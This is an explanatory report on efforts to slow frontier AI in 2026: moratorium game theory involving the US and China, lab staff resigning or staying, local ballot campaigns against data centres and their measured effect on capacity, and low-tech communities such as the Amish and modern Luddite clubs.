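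Those controls are hard to reconcile with Amodei's third step. He wants Washington to cooperate with Beijing on safety while denying it chips, and Xi Jinping has already dismissed Amodei's September call. Rivals sometimes do both, and Amodei points to a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House agreed in September to establish with China. A hotline lets each side warn the other after something goes wrong, which is much easier than checking how fast the other is training models.

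Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei allows, and that the objection about China would be manageable if it were the only one. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, which suggests that he would not, in which case his disagreement with the protesters outside his office isn't really about China.

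Some supporters of a moratorium argued in 2026 that governments could accept one out of self-interest if they expected the race to end badly for their own countries. To illustrate when this would work, suppose a government values winning the race to superintelligence at 100, losing it at 10, a moratorium at 40, and a loss of control that kills everybody at 0.

| Its chance of winning | Value of racing if nobody loses control | The moratorium is better when the risk of losing control is above |
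|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 | 0% (always better) |
| 50% | 55 | 27% |
| 80% | 82 | 51% |

In this example, a country that is behind should want the moratorium even if it thinks the technology is perfectly safe, while the leading country should want it only if it thinks disaster is more likely than not. This is a problem for campaigners in Washington because the United States leads and its government has so far treated the danger as modest. The example is also encouraging for them, because the worse a country thinks defeat would be, the less racing is worth to it. A government that dreads losing to China therefore has a stronger reason to want a treaty that China obeys.

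The last condition is crucial because a government that suspects the other side of cheating will value the moratorium at much less than 40 and may race anyway. Supporters of such a treaty admit that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that inspections could leak secrets, but they think racing is worse.

### Leaving or staying

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio urged employees who prioritize safety to quit, in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had already quit, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Others with similar fears have stayed, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science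 at Anthropic. He puts the risk of extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, though he judges current models low-risk.

Whether leaving slows a lab depends on the employee's job. If an engineer who runs pre-training and is hard to replace leaves, the company loses time. If a researcher who studies how models misbehave leaves, the company does less safety work, and its pace probably stays the same or even increases if the money goes to something else. The people most likely to follow Bengio's advice often do this kind of safety research.

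The effect of resignations also depends on how many people resign. If all 546 Anthropic employees who signed in July had resigned together, the loss of almost a tenth of its staff would have delayed some of the company's work, but nobody organised this. A handful of separate resignations has an effect mainly through publicity, and Coxon's was widely publicised.

Staying at a lab also has advantages. The July letter was news because its signatories still worked at the labs, and Anthropic can move 100 people to safety work only if they haven't left. But employees have to be careful about what they say in public. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers were among the harshest critics of the evaluators' terms in November. They could judge those terms partly because they knew what an employee normally sees. People who leave can also join evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which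 need staff who understand how labs work.

Amodei describes job candidates telling the companies they rejected which safety practice decided their choice. This offers a way to influence several labs without quitting any. Mowshowitz likes the idea but argues that candidates know what Anthropic hopes to hear, so some may name a practice they don't much care about. The other companies would then be copying something that mattered less to recruits than the companies thought.

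## Local campaigns against data centres

The officials who grant permits for data centres usually answer to people who live nearby, so residents can delay a project without persuading an executive or a member of Congress. Many more groups have fought data centres than have marched outside AI labs, though mostly for reasons that have little to do with advanced AI.

### How residents stop a project

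A developer who wants to build on farmland usually needs a council or county board to rezone the land or annex it into a city. Residents object at the hearing, and the developer often withdraws before the vote. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Natelli Investments withdrew its plans for a 250-megawatt data centre in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and petitions. Natelli blamed changes to the zoning rules, so it is unclear how much the protesters contributed.

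Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, explain that developers would rather withdraw a proposal than give opponents a public rejection that other counties can cite. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data centre construction to investors and technology companies.

Residents can also challenge permits, which takes longer but can affect much bigger projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues follow Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico meant for OpenAI. Oracle planned to power it with two sets of gas turbines. The developer asked for permits that capped each set just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the two sets could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The regulators received about 7,155 comments, ordered a public hearing,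 and postponed their decision from April 2026 to July.

Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis doesn't expect it to have power until 2029. Opponents slowed every step, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The plan also conflicted with air-quality and land rules, which helped them a lot.

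A moratorium on data centres is usually a freeze on new applications, and it generally doesn't revoke approvals that a developer already has. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most local moratoriums give officials time to write rules. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* lists a 180-day pause in Coweta County, Georgia, and a one-year pause in Groton, Connecticut, which later banned data centres larger than 12,500 square feet.

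Residents who don't trust their council can sometimes take the question to voters. In Ohio they can collect signatures for an amendment to the city charter, which is harder for a later council to undo than an ordinary local law. They can also try to remove the officials who approved a project.

### Upper Sandusky, Ohio

Upper Sandusky is a city of 6,600 people surrounded by farmland. In June 2026 Smartland Energy proposed a $900 million development on about 146 acres at its northern edge, with data centres and a 150-megawatt gas power plant. Tom's Guide's *A town of 6,600 people* reports that a resident shared the local newspaper's story about the proposal on Facebook, and hundreds of people reposted it. Angela Huffman, who runs the national non-profit Farm Action and whose family farms nearby, contacted the resident, and they started a group that grew to about 700 members.

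Members went to public meetings and requested government records. Smartland withdrew its zoning request but kept looking for local support, so the residents kept campaigning. They asked the council for a 12-month moratorium, and on 6 July it unanimously approved a six-month one.

The moratorium gave campaigners time to get a permanent limit onto the November ballot. Lawyers from Conserve Ohio, a statewide group, helped them draft a charter amendment that would ban data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts. Officials had told them they needed 155 valid signatures. They handed in 301 on 3 August, but election officials accepted only 192, and the charter turned out to require 212. Hours before the deadline, they handed in another 50, of which officials accepted 37, bringing the total to 229, 17 more than they needed.

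On 3 November, nearly 77 per cent of voters supported the ban, by 1,893 votes to 568. There is no obvious explanation for the result other than the campaign, but it is less clear that the residents stopped a data centre. According to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026), Smartland said it would not build or run the data centre itself. It planned to sell electricity to a potential customer next door, who would still have needed the city's approval. Even without the ban, the project might have failed for lack of a customer.

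The ban also applies only within the city limits. Some townships outside have no comparable zoning protection, and Huffman's group has started working with people there.

Voters in other Ohio towns passed similar bans, some after more trouble with officials or developers:

- **Sunbury.** The council voted unanimously to put a citizens' ban on the ballot, as 1808Delaware (2026) reported, and 79 per cent of voters approved it.
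- **Trenton.** The council refused a similar petition. It said the residents needed 820 signatures, while they said the state constitution required 128, and they had 336. The Supreme Court of Ohio (2026) sided with the residents on 1 September, and Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) explains the dispute. About 80 per cent voted for the ban.
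- **Urbana.** Voters banned data centres above 7.5 megawatts, but the developer Thor Equities had already sued over an earlier moratorium and zoning changes. According to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026), Thor offered the city $50 million to settle and let it build. If the city fights on and loses, it could owe more than $100 million.

Trenton's ban blocks a plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon data centre, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). It may not affect a 250-megawatt one that the property company Prologis had already started building, because developers can gain "vested rights" to finish a project under the rules that applied when it began. Prologis says the vote doesn't affect its project, but Nick Owens, a co-founder of Conserve Ohio, told WCPO that the company may not have vested rights yet because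 it has only prepared the site (*Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*). Ohio's courts haven't settled when a project this large acquires vested rights.

### How the opposition grew

Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks local opposition, estimates that opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months, and they now operate in 49 states.

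The blocked or delayed projects have also become smaller on average. According to Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026), opponents blocked or delayed 20 projects worth about $96 billion in the second quarter of 2025, or $4.8 billion each. The average in early 2026 was $1.7 billion. A few giant projects can dominate a quarter's total value, so the number of projects is probably a better measure of how far the opposition has spread.

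Moratoriums spread quickly too. The investor who writes Interconnected listed 55 active local moratoriums on a public dashboard in April 2026 and 183 in August. Other counts are much higher because they include more kinds of rule. For example, the total in The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback* includes restrictions on noise, water and distance from houses, which developers can often meet by changing their designs.

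States were slower to act. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it in April. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium, which paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres (the very large ones that companies such as Amazon and Google use) for up to a year. The moratorium's size threshold is 50 megawatts, according to Brookings. In September, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. The regulator resumed its reviews on 17 November, two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for re-election.

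The local votes on 3 November were the clearest sign of public opinion. Organisations counted the measures differently:

| Source of the count | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National Law Review (2026) | 41 | 40 for limits |
| Cleanview, which tracks energy and data centre projects | 41 | At least 36 for limits, on unofficial returns |
| Ohio Capital Journal, in WOWO | 47 | 44 for limits, one against, two undecided |
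| Redbud Consulting, in Thornton and Ford | At least 45 | Nearly all for limits |

Voters in Piqua, Ohio, approved a data centre ban by a landslide. They also removed the mayor and two other commissioners, who had approved a data centre for Meta a year earlier. It isn't clear that the ban applies to that project, which is already under way.

The exception was Harwood, a town of about 800 in North Dakota, where roughly three-quarters of voters rejected a measure to slow industrial projects. Thornton and Ford report that construction there had begun less than a month after residents heard about the data centre. The mayor and the chamber of commerce opposed the measure, and a councilman warned that the developer might take its site, and its taxes, out of the town. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign, said the ballot wording was so unfavourable that "even I would've voted no".

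Campaigners were proud of winning with little money. The campaign group Data Center Resistance, quoted in Capital B, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent residents by about 100 to 1 nationwide. The group has a reason to favour a high figure, and Capital B doesn't explain how the group calculated it. In Trenton, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and Prologis funded a group that canvassed and bought advertisements against the ban. Residents voted four to one for the ban, even though the city had promised them a year without its general property tax and 30 per cent off YMCA memberships if the data centres went ahead.

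Elon Musk spent far more on the midterms, $474 million, but it went to Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, and most of it had no direct connection to these town votes.

### Bills, water and noise

Most of these voters were not trying to slow AI. Isabel Nissley, who covered the Ohio campaigns for the radio station WVXU, says the main issue was affordability. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) includes her list of concerns, which starts with electricity bills, followed by noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about the projects. According to Brookings, the most common worries in polls are environmental effects, costs and having large technology companies nearby. In cities with a long history of industrial pollution, some campaigners also see the data centres as another burden on Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

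Huffman, whose group won in Upper Sandusky, told reporters that she does not oppose AI. In October, the Freeze AI coalition tried to link complaints like these to a demand about frontier models, but the November ballot measures concerned buildings and power capacity.

Local opposition is large and crosses party lines. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 72 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. A Heatmap Pro poll in June found seven in ten Americans opposed to having one near their home. Both polls asked about nearby data centres, and people who oppose living near one may still use the services that data centres provide.

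Whether data centres have raised electricity bills is less certain than voters think. Rogelberg cites projections that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 per cent by the end of the decade. But the International Energy Agency has found no clear relationship yet between data centre growth and prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). A data centre that uses spare capacity and pays its share of grid costs can lower everyone's bills, but bills rise if the grid needs upgrades and the utility spreads the cost over all its customers.

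Local anger may not slow frontier AI, because a company can meet residents' demands and keep building. It can pay for its own grid connection, recycle its water and put up a noise barrier. According to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), most winning candidates for governor in November had campaigned on making data centres pay their grid costs, not on stopping them. Rystad, an energy research firm, expects the elections to change the terms of data centre growth more than its pace.

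### How much capacity the campaigns delay

SemiAnalysis checked each active restriction against records of thousands of projects and published the results in October. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that moratoriums cover areas with about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres, but only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, will probably open late. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online across the United States in 2027. Builders had already started on 22 gigawatts of that, and most of the rest had financing.

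A moratorium changes a data centre's opening date only if it covers the site, is in force when the developer needs approval, and cannot be avoided. Most fail at least one of these tests. Michigan's 45 moratoriums cover almost no planned capacity, and Google is building there on land that already had the right zoning. Brownsville, Texas, removed the site of a planned SpaceX data centre from its city limits, so the city's moratorium did not apply there. A moratorium did work in a Pennsylvania township, which adopted it before the developer NorthPoint had filed for the approval it needed. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

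The audit left out Texas's permit pause, which could easily matter more than all the local pauses. Rystad included Texas and estimated how much capacity would open at least three months late under several scenarios. These depend mostly on what governor-elect Gina Hinojosa does, as she has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January 2027.

| What happens in Texas | Capacity delayed |
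|---|---|
| No new pause | About 1 GW nationwide |
| A new pause until September 2027, when new rules take effect | About 3 GW |
| The same pause, but agencies then take six to eight months to issue approvals instead of two | About 7 GW |
| Pauses last another year | More than 10 GW |

In the last case, the United States would have about 170 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177, a loss of 4 per cent. Rystad expects 121 gigawatts to be added from 2027 to 2030, or about 2.5 gigawatts a month on average, so the shortfall is roughly three months of construction. It thinks most of the delayed capacity would open by the end of 2030.

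Pauses affect so little capacity because only 16 per cent of what Rystad expects to be built still needs approval. Slow construction delays more capacity than pauses do. Nearly a third of what Rystad expects for 2027 and 2028 will miss its planned year because construction takes longer than developers say. The Week's *Data centers* lists reasons including shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid connections, as well as local opposition. The week after New York's moratorium began, Latitude Media reported that the forecaster BNEF had nearly doubled its estimate of American data centres' demand for power.

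### Why the totals disagree

Data Center Watch's $130 billion in three months sounds much larger than SemiAnalysis's 2.3 gigawatts. Part of the difference is the unit. Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt includes $30 billion of hardware, which developers' announcements don't always count. Smartland's $900 million for a 150-megawatt site works out at only $6 billion per gigawatt. Depending on the price, $130 billion could mean very different amounts of computing:

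| Price per gigawatt | What $130 billion would buy | Share of the 300 GW announced for 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $44 billion (with hardware) | 3 GW | 1% |
| $14 billion (without hardware) | 9 GW | 3% |
| $6 billion (Upper Sandusky) | 22 GW | 7% |

So even if all 75 projects had been cancelled, the loss would have been a small part of what developers have announced. Announcements are also a poor guide to what they will build. Rystad expects fewer than half of the 300 gigawatts to open on time or at all by 2030, and Knuhtsen and colleagues note that in April the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. A developer can announce a project without financing, equipment or a customer, and a county board that rejects such a project is blocking something that probably would not have been built.

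The total for "blocked or delayed" projects counts delays and cancellations alike at a project's full value. If a hearing holds up a $5 billion campus for two months, the total includes the whole $5 billion. It also counts a project that moves to the next county as a loss, without subtracting that county's gain.

SemiAnalysis's audit has the opposite limitation. It checks whether a moratorium will delay known projects, so it misses developers who considered a hostile county and never applied. That effect would appear late, because it can take more than four years to go from buying land to finishing a data centre. The audit's focus on 2027 is reasonable for investors but is of little use for judging 2030, when today's refusals would take effect. Archie Hall, an Economist journalist who visited Michigan and Ohio, thought the bigger risk was to new projects but guessed that it would change where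 companies build more than whether they build.

SemiAnalysis also criticised the claim that half of the capacity due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. The research firm Sightline Climate had warned that up to half of the world's projects due that year could face delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). By April, Sightline counted only about 5 of 12 gigawatts in the United States as under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis replied that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that, and that their forecast for those companies' 2026 projects had changed by about 1 per cent in six months. SemiAnalysis sells competing data, but it uses satellite images of building sites, which are better evidence than press releases.

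### Where the projects go next

When a town defeats a data centre, the project usually moves somewhere else, and most residents would be happy with that. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe large companies buying land in several places at once, so that they can quietly drop a site and move to one with less opposition. Towns also compete for projects. The developer of the Harwood data centre originally planned to build it in Fargo, a larger city, but moved after objecting to Fargo's fees.

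Critics of New York's moratorium likewise argued that investors could take their money to other states. *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) compared New York's 9.8 gigawatts of planned capacity with 36.4 in Virginia and 98.6 in Texas, though Texas stopped issuing permits two months later.

Developers find it harder to move projects elsewhere as more places restrict data centres. After the midterms, Cleanview counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had imposed or promised a pause. These states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, or 41 per cent of the national total. Texas accounts for 88.4 gigawatts of that, and the other eight states hold about 18 per cent of the national total. Hinojosa, the Texas governor-elect, will face a Republican state senate, so she could probably impose a pause through her regulators but would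 need a deal with the senate to make it law.

Cleanview's 41 per cent is the share of capacity these governors could affect, not a forecast of how much they will delay. The candidates promised pauses only until new rules were ready, and the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction nationwide are much less at risk. Cleanview also asks whether developers will move to Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, where candidates who backed moratoriums lost, or leave the country. Google announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysia the same week, though nothing suggests that the vote caused it.

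A pause on data centres would affect some frontier labs more than others. All of OpenAI's planned American projects are in states whose new governors backed a pause while campaigning. In New Mexico, Governor-elect Deb Haaland wrote that Project Jupiter would "not exist" under her. But most of the campus is already under construction, and her promised order would last only until the state had adopted protections. OpenAI could also pay to rent computing from companies with sites elsewhere.

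A Senate bill, S.4214, would impose a national moratorium, which would stop developers from moving projects to other states. The Democratic Representative Frank Pallone has also called for one. According to *Resolved*, a guide for student debaters, no existing law clearly lets the federal government ban construction, so Congress would have to pass one under its power to regulate interstate commerce. Federal agencies can use grid connections, pollution permits and environmental reviews to delay a data centre, but not to prohibit it. Unpassed bills lapse in January 2027, and President Trump, who would have to sign a new one, is helping companies build data centres.

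Even a complete American moratorium would not stop data centres abroad or prevent developers from using the chips they already have. Its effect would also depend on how many of the blocked sites were meant for training frontier models, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute is probably used for other purposes.

### The case against moratoriums

Opponents of moratoriums say that towns are turning down money. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that data centres support 74,000 jobs and add $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy, as Getlen reports. They also expected unconstrained demand for power in the state to double within ten years, and thought it would be very hard to build enough supply. A town can get a large share of a data centre's tax revenue while the whole region pays for the grid, so the balance of benefits and costs depends on where people live.

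Brookings argues that a moratorium can't replace proper oversight. A pause only gives officials time to write rules. The limits voters have adopted may also be crude. National Law Review notes complaints that a 25-megawatt threshold has no clear technical basis and is hard to measure. But such a cap does separate ordinary data centres from giant ones, which is mostly what the voters wanted.

Some critics argue that restricting construction amounts to a strategic concession to China. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarises this argument and the reply that letting companies build without limits isn't a neutral choice either. If Rystad's estimate of three months of construction is right, the concession is small. Critics can't easily claim both that moratoriums are ineffective and that they will lead to losing the race with China. The same estimate also makes it hard for campaigners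 to claim that local votes will slow AI.

The investor Kevin O'Leary, who is backing a huge data centre in Utah, has claimed that Chinese entities fund the opposition. Experts told Rogelberg there was little evidence of this, and Brookings adds that the claim ignores people's genuine worries about electricity and water.

Restrictions may also help the biggest companies. According to National Law Review, sites with approvals and power become more valuable when new ones are harder to get, so their owners can charge higher rents. Rystad thinks the lasting change will be the price of reserving grid capacity. From January, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt on new contracts. For a one-gigawatt campus, that is up to $1.5 billion. This could stop a speculative developer, but it is only about 3 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of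 the finished campus. A frontier lab or its cloud provider can probably afford it, and would then face fewer rivals for electricity.

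## Living with little technology, on and off the grid

Voters in Ohio used local law to keep data centres out of their towns. Other people have tried to keep AI, and often much older technology, out of their own lives, though few of them say they are trying to slow AI research. Some swap a smartphone for a flip phone, some leave their jobs, and some belong to churches that have restricted new devices for more than a century.

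### From flip phones to farms

Students at American colleges have formed Luddite clubs, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Members trade smartphones for flip phones and leave social media, according to The Progressive. NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) reports that the clubs are spreading and that many members share a worry about social media and mental health. NYC Off Tech, a newsletter of low-tech events, listed a Sunday afternoon meeting of New York's Luddite Club at the Central Library in May 2026.

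The newsletter also advertised the Summer of Ludd, a week of free events in New York that began on 28 June. The festival had no website, so people rang a phone number to hear the day's programme. A news report quoted on Suzanne's Mom's Blog says the organisers printed more than 15,000 guidebooks. 404 Media's *Being a Luddite Is Fun Again* describes a workshop on flirting without dating apps, a phone-free rave and lessons in internet piracy. About a hundred people in pointed gnome hats marched across Lower Manhattan over the Fourth of July weekend and held a mock trial of OpenAI and Sam Altman in a park. Witnesses accused the company of training its models on artists' work and polluting the air with data centres. One witness had got into trouble for using AI to write an essay. The crowd found Altman guilty and stamped on a cardboard phone.

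The organisers were anonymous and spoke to journalists through a puppet made of rubbish. They said they wanted to build places and habits that would let people stop relying on big technology companies, and they asked nothing of developers. A pamphlet quoted by The Free Press described the aim as getting people "off big tech, into Public Space".

Chad Whitacre was head of open source at the software company Sentry (Belshaw, *Retiring from tech to work at Home Depot*). On 28 May 2026 he posted scans of a typewritten letter saying that he was leaving the trade to live offline. In the letter, quoted by Willison (2026), he calls AI "the last straw" and says he intends to be "AI Amish". By this he means living roughly as people did in 1980, with a car and electric light but without AI or doomscrolling. In February he had spent three days of more than 12 hours each using Claude Code, Anthropic's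 programming tool. When he unplugged, he felt that he had been sharing his inner monologue with a computer system owned by a large company. He wanted his attention and his family life back, and he didn't mention the risk of extinction.

Intentional communities, whose members choose to live together around shared values, disagree about AI. The winter 2025 issue of *Communities*, a magazine for them, was about AI. Its editor, Chris Roth, tells of a fellow resident in Oregon who asked an AI about the air during a wildfire and was told it was good, while Roth and the resident were breathing smoke. Roth has avoided using AI and compares it with industrial farming, which many of these communities refuse to buy from. But Roth published AI-generated graphics and one partly AI-generated article, and says that most of the issue's harshest critics of AI use it a little.

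Anti-Tech Resistance, founded in France in 2022, wants to destroy industrial technology and return to pre-industrial tools. Much of its thinking comes from Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs. The group works in the open, and people who follow it know only of legal activism, mostly conferences and demonstrations, though it also blockaded a cyber security event in Rennes in 2024, partly over military uses of AI. Its aim is not moderate, even if its methods are legal, because ending industrial technology would take away modern medicine and much of the food supply along with AI.

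### How an Amish district decides on a device

The Amish, a Christian group with roots in sixteenth-century Europe, have the longest experience of deciding together which technologies to use. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 of them live in North America, in 3,285 church districts of roughly 20 to 40 households. Each district makes its own rules, and the historian Nolt explains how in *You hold the whole world in your hand*.

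Usually somebody starts using a new device, often for business, that the existing rules don't mention. Members talk about it informally, compare it with what tradition allows, and look at what neighbouring districts have done. Twice a year, before communion, the district reviews its *Ordnung*, the mostly unwritten rules that members live by. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop can't decide alone, but he runs the agenda, so he can delay a decision or ignore a device while its use spreads. Whoever wants the change has to justify it, and members who have gone too far may have to give up the device. Members promise at baptism to obey the rules, and breaking that promise can lead to excommunication, according to Elizabethtown College.

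The members judge a device by whether it will make people less dependent on one another, so many districts let a member hire a driver but not own a car. Rules are strictest in schools, looser in homes and loosest at work.

The Amish can take decades to decide how to use a technology such as the telephone. Early in the twentieth century, Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones at home. Gossip over the lines caused a series of quarrels, and in 1910 the families disconnected their phones. Later they put shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. Amish building contractors began using cell phones in the early 1990s, and acceptance was growing until the phones came with cameras, texting and the internet. Some districts have since replaced them with a box that only carries calls over the cellular network to an ordinary cordless phone.

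A community can also redesign a device until it is acceptable. *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a settlement Ems studied, where about 100 construction crews left home every day and needed a phone, but ministers feared that private text messages would lead to affairs. They agreed on a landline phone wired to a cellular adapter and powered from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is too bulky to carry, and the rest of the crew can hear every call. The Classic Word Processor, a computer without internet access, follows the same idea, though some communities have banned it. Its inventor, a Mennonite named Allen Hoover, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sells perhaps 400 a year.

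Outsiders could copy parts of the method, such as the trial period, the regular review and the vote. Ems warns against copying all of it, citing limited schooling, strict gender roles and the shunning of people who are excommunicated. Members also don't always follow the rules. Ems often met people who owned a cell phone despite their church's ban, and one minister she knew had a smartphone and a Facebook account.

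The method also depends on deciding late. An Amish district can watch for years what a device does to its neighbours before it decides. Campaigners who fear that superintelligence could kill everyone don't expect to have that chance. And a district decides only whether its own members may use something that others have already built.

### AI by telephone

Most Amish rules on technology are about devices, but people no longer need a particular device to use AI. Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old in Holmes County, Ohio, belongs to a church that bans smartphones. When he had to research an excavating machine for his employer, he called 1-800-CHATGPT from his flip phone, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*. Daniel Wengerd is a minister whose congregation rejected smartphones and social media but accepted flip phones, e-bikes and filtered internet access. Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling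 in Love With AI* (2026), in New York Magazine, opens with a Valentine that Daniel Wengerd wrote to his wife with a chatbot's help.

Business is the more common reason. Ian Wengerd, who runs a metal-fabrication company with about 30 workers, says he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail, according to Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*. The heads of AI labs argue similarly that one company can't stop while its rivals carry on.

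AI is still unusual in Holmes County. Marcus Yoder, a historian there, estimates that fewer than half of the local Amish are online and that under 10 per cent of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is fewer than 2,000 people.

Some ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities have tried to ban AI outright. Rabbis of the Skverer sect, based in the village of New Square, New York, forbade members to use any AI. They compared it to the unfiltered internet and warned of obscenity and heresy, according to The Forward. In January 2026, rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey, were alarmed to learn that people could reach AI by dialling a number from a phone without internet access. Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction* reports that a rabbinical committee in Israel can block such numbers but nobody in the United States can. The rabbis responded with a communal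 fast and planned to promote phones that block AI services (The Forward).

One ultra-Orthodox sect's ban on AI may have come too late. Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University informally surveyed ultra-Orthodox Americans in 2025, and 94 per cent of respondents used AI at least once a week, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ*. An informal survey probably reaches the people who are most online, and most respondents presumably didn't belong to the sect with the ban. Still, the figure suggests that the wider community has not kept AI out.

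### What the first Luddites did

According to Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*, many of the original Luddites were highly skilled machine operators, and the stocking frame, which they often attacked, was more than 200 years old. They objected to how employers were using it, although people now use "Luddite" for somebody who fears or can't work new technology. Murray State University lists two grievances behind the first attacks, in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Employers used wide frames to make cheap material, which they cut up and sewed into poor stockings, and they hired workers who had not finished the legally required seven-year apprenticeship.

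Griffin adds in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that machine breakers often smashed machines because they belonged to employers who were cutting their pay, not because they objected to the machines themselves. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". Workers could not bargain through trade unions, which Parliament had outlawed in 1799 (Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*).

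Modern accounts that correct the Luddites' reputation can understate their violence. The Luddites wrote petitions and held public protests, but they also smashed frames, burned some factories, threatened informers with death and killed a mill owner in Yorkshire. The state killed more people. Soldiers and mill guards shot protesters, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, and 17 men were hanged after trials at York in January 1813, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. Even if breaking machines counts as non-violent, the death threats alone would put the Luddites outside non-violent action.

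Gyges argues in *Against the Luddites* that the Luddites don't deserve rehabilitation, and describes them as violent defenders of guild privilege and male supremacy. There is some truth in this, since the apprenticeship rule kept other workers out of the trade, but the rule also protected wages when workers had few other ways to do so. The journalist Brian Merchant, who calls himself a Luddite, told NPR that real Luddites oppose technology being used to exploit people. That fits the grievances of 1811 quite well and is a demand to redirect technology. The New York marchers borrowed a Luddite slogan for the hammer they carried to the mock trial, where they broke no machine except a cardboard one.

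### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that lets them down by leaving (exit) or by staying and complaining (voice). Exit puts pressure on a company when its managers notice the lost income and try to win customers back. It fails if new customers arrive faster than old ones leave. It can also weaken voice, because the people who care enough to leave may be the ones who would have complained most effectively.

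Exit and voice can overlap. Hirschman thought that the hippies, who withdrew conspicuously from American society, were closer to voice than earlier Americans who simply moved west. By that reasoning, the gnomes' march was almost entirely voice, and Whitacre's letter was an exit with some voice in it. The Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York are nearly pure exit. Nolt reports that they won't speak into a telephone but ask neighbours to make calls for them.

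Nolt and Ems both studied how limits on technology work inside Amish communities. Neither tried to measure any effect on the companies that make the technology or on the pace of AI research, so the claim that abstaining slows AI rests on argument and rough arithmetic.

### Fewer customers

Abstaining could slow AI by reducing the money available to build it. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in autumn 2026. The table compares this with some of the groups above, assuming, very generously, that every member would otherwise have paid for a $20 monthly subscription.

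| Group | People | Share of ChatGPT's weekly users | Income lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchers at the mock trial | 100 | 0.00001% | $24,000 |
| Residents of New Square | 10,000 | 0.0008% | $2.4 million |
| One reader for each Summer of Ludd guidebook | 15,000 | 0.001% | $3.6 million |
| All the Amish in North America, including children | 421,200 | 0.035% | $101 million |

The amount in the last row is only 0.2 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI had committed to spend on compute in 2026. About one in 12 ChatGPT users pays, so a more realistic figure for the Amish would be around $8 million. About 21 million subscribers, roughly 50 times the Amish population or a fifth of OpenAI's paying customers, would have to leave for a year to remove a tenth of that budget.

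ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users between February and September, equivalent to adding the Amish population every seven or eight hours.

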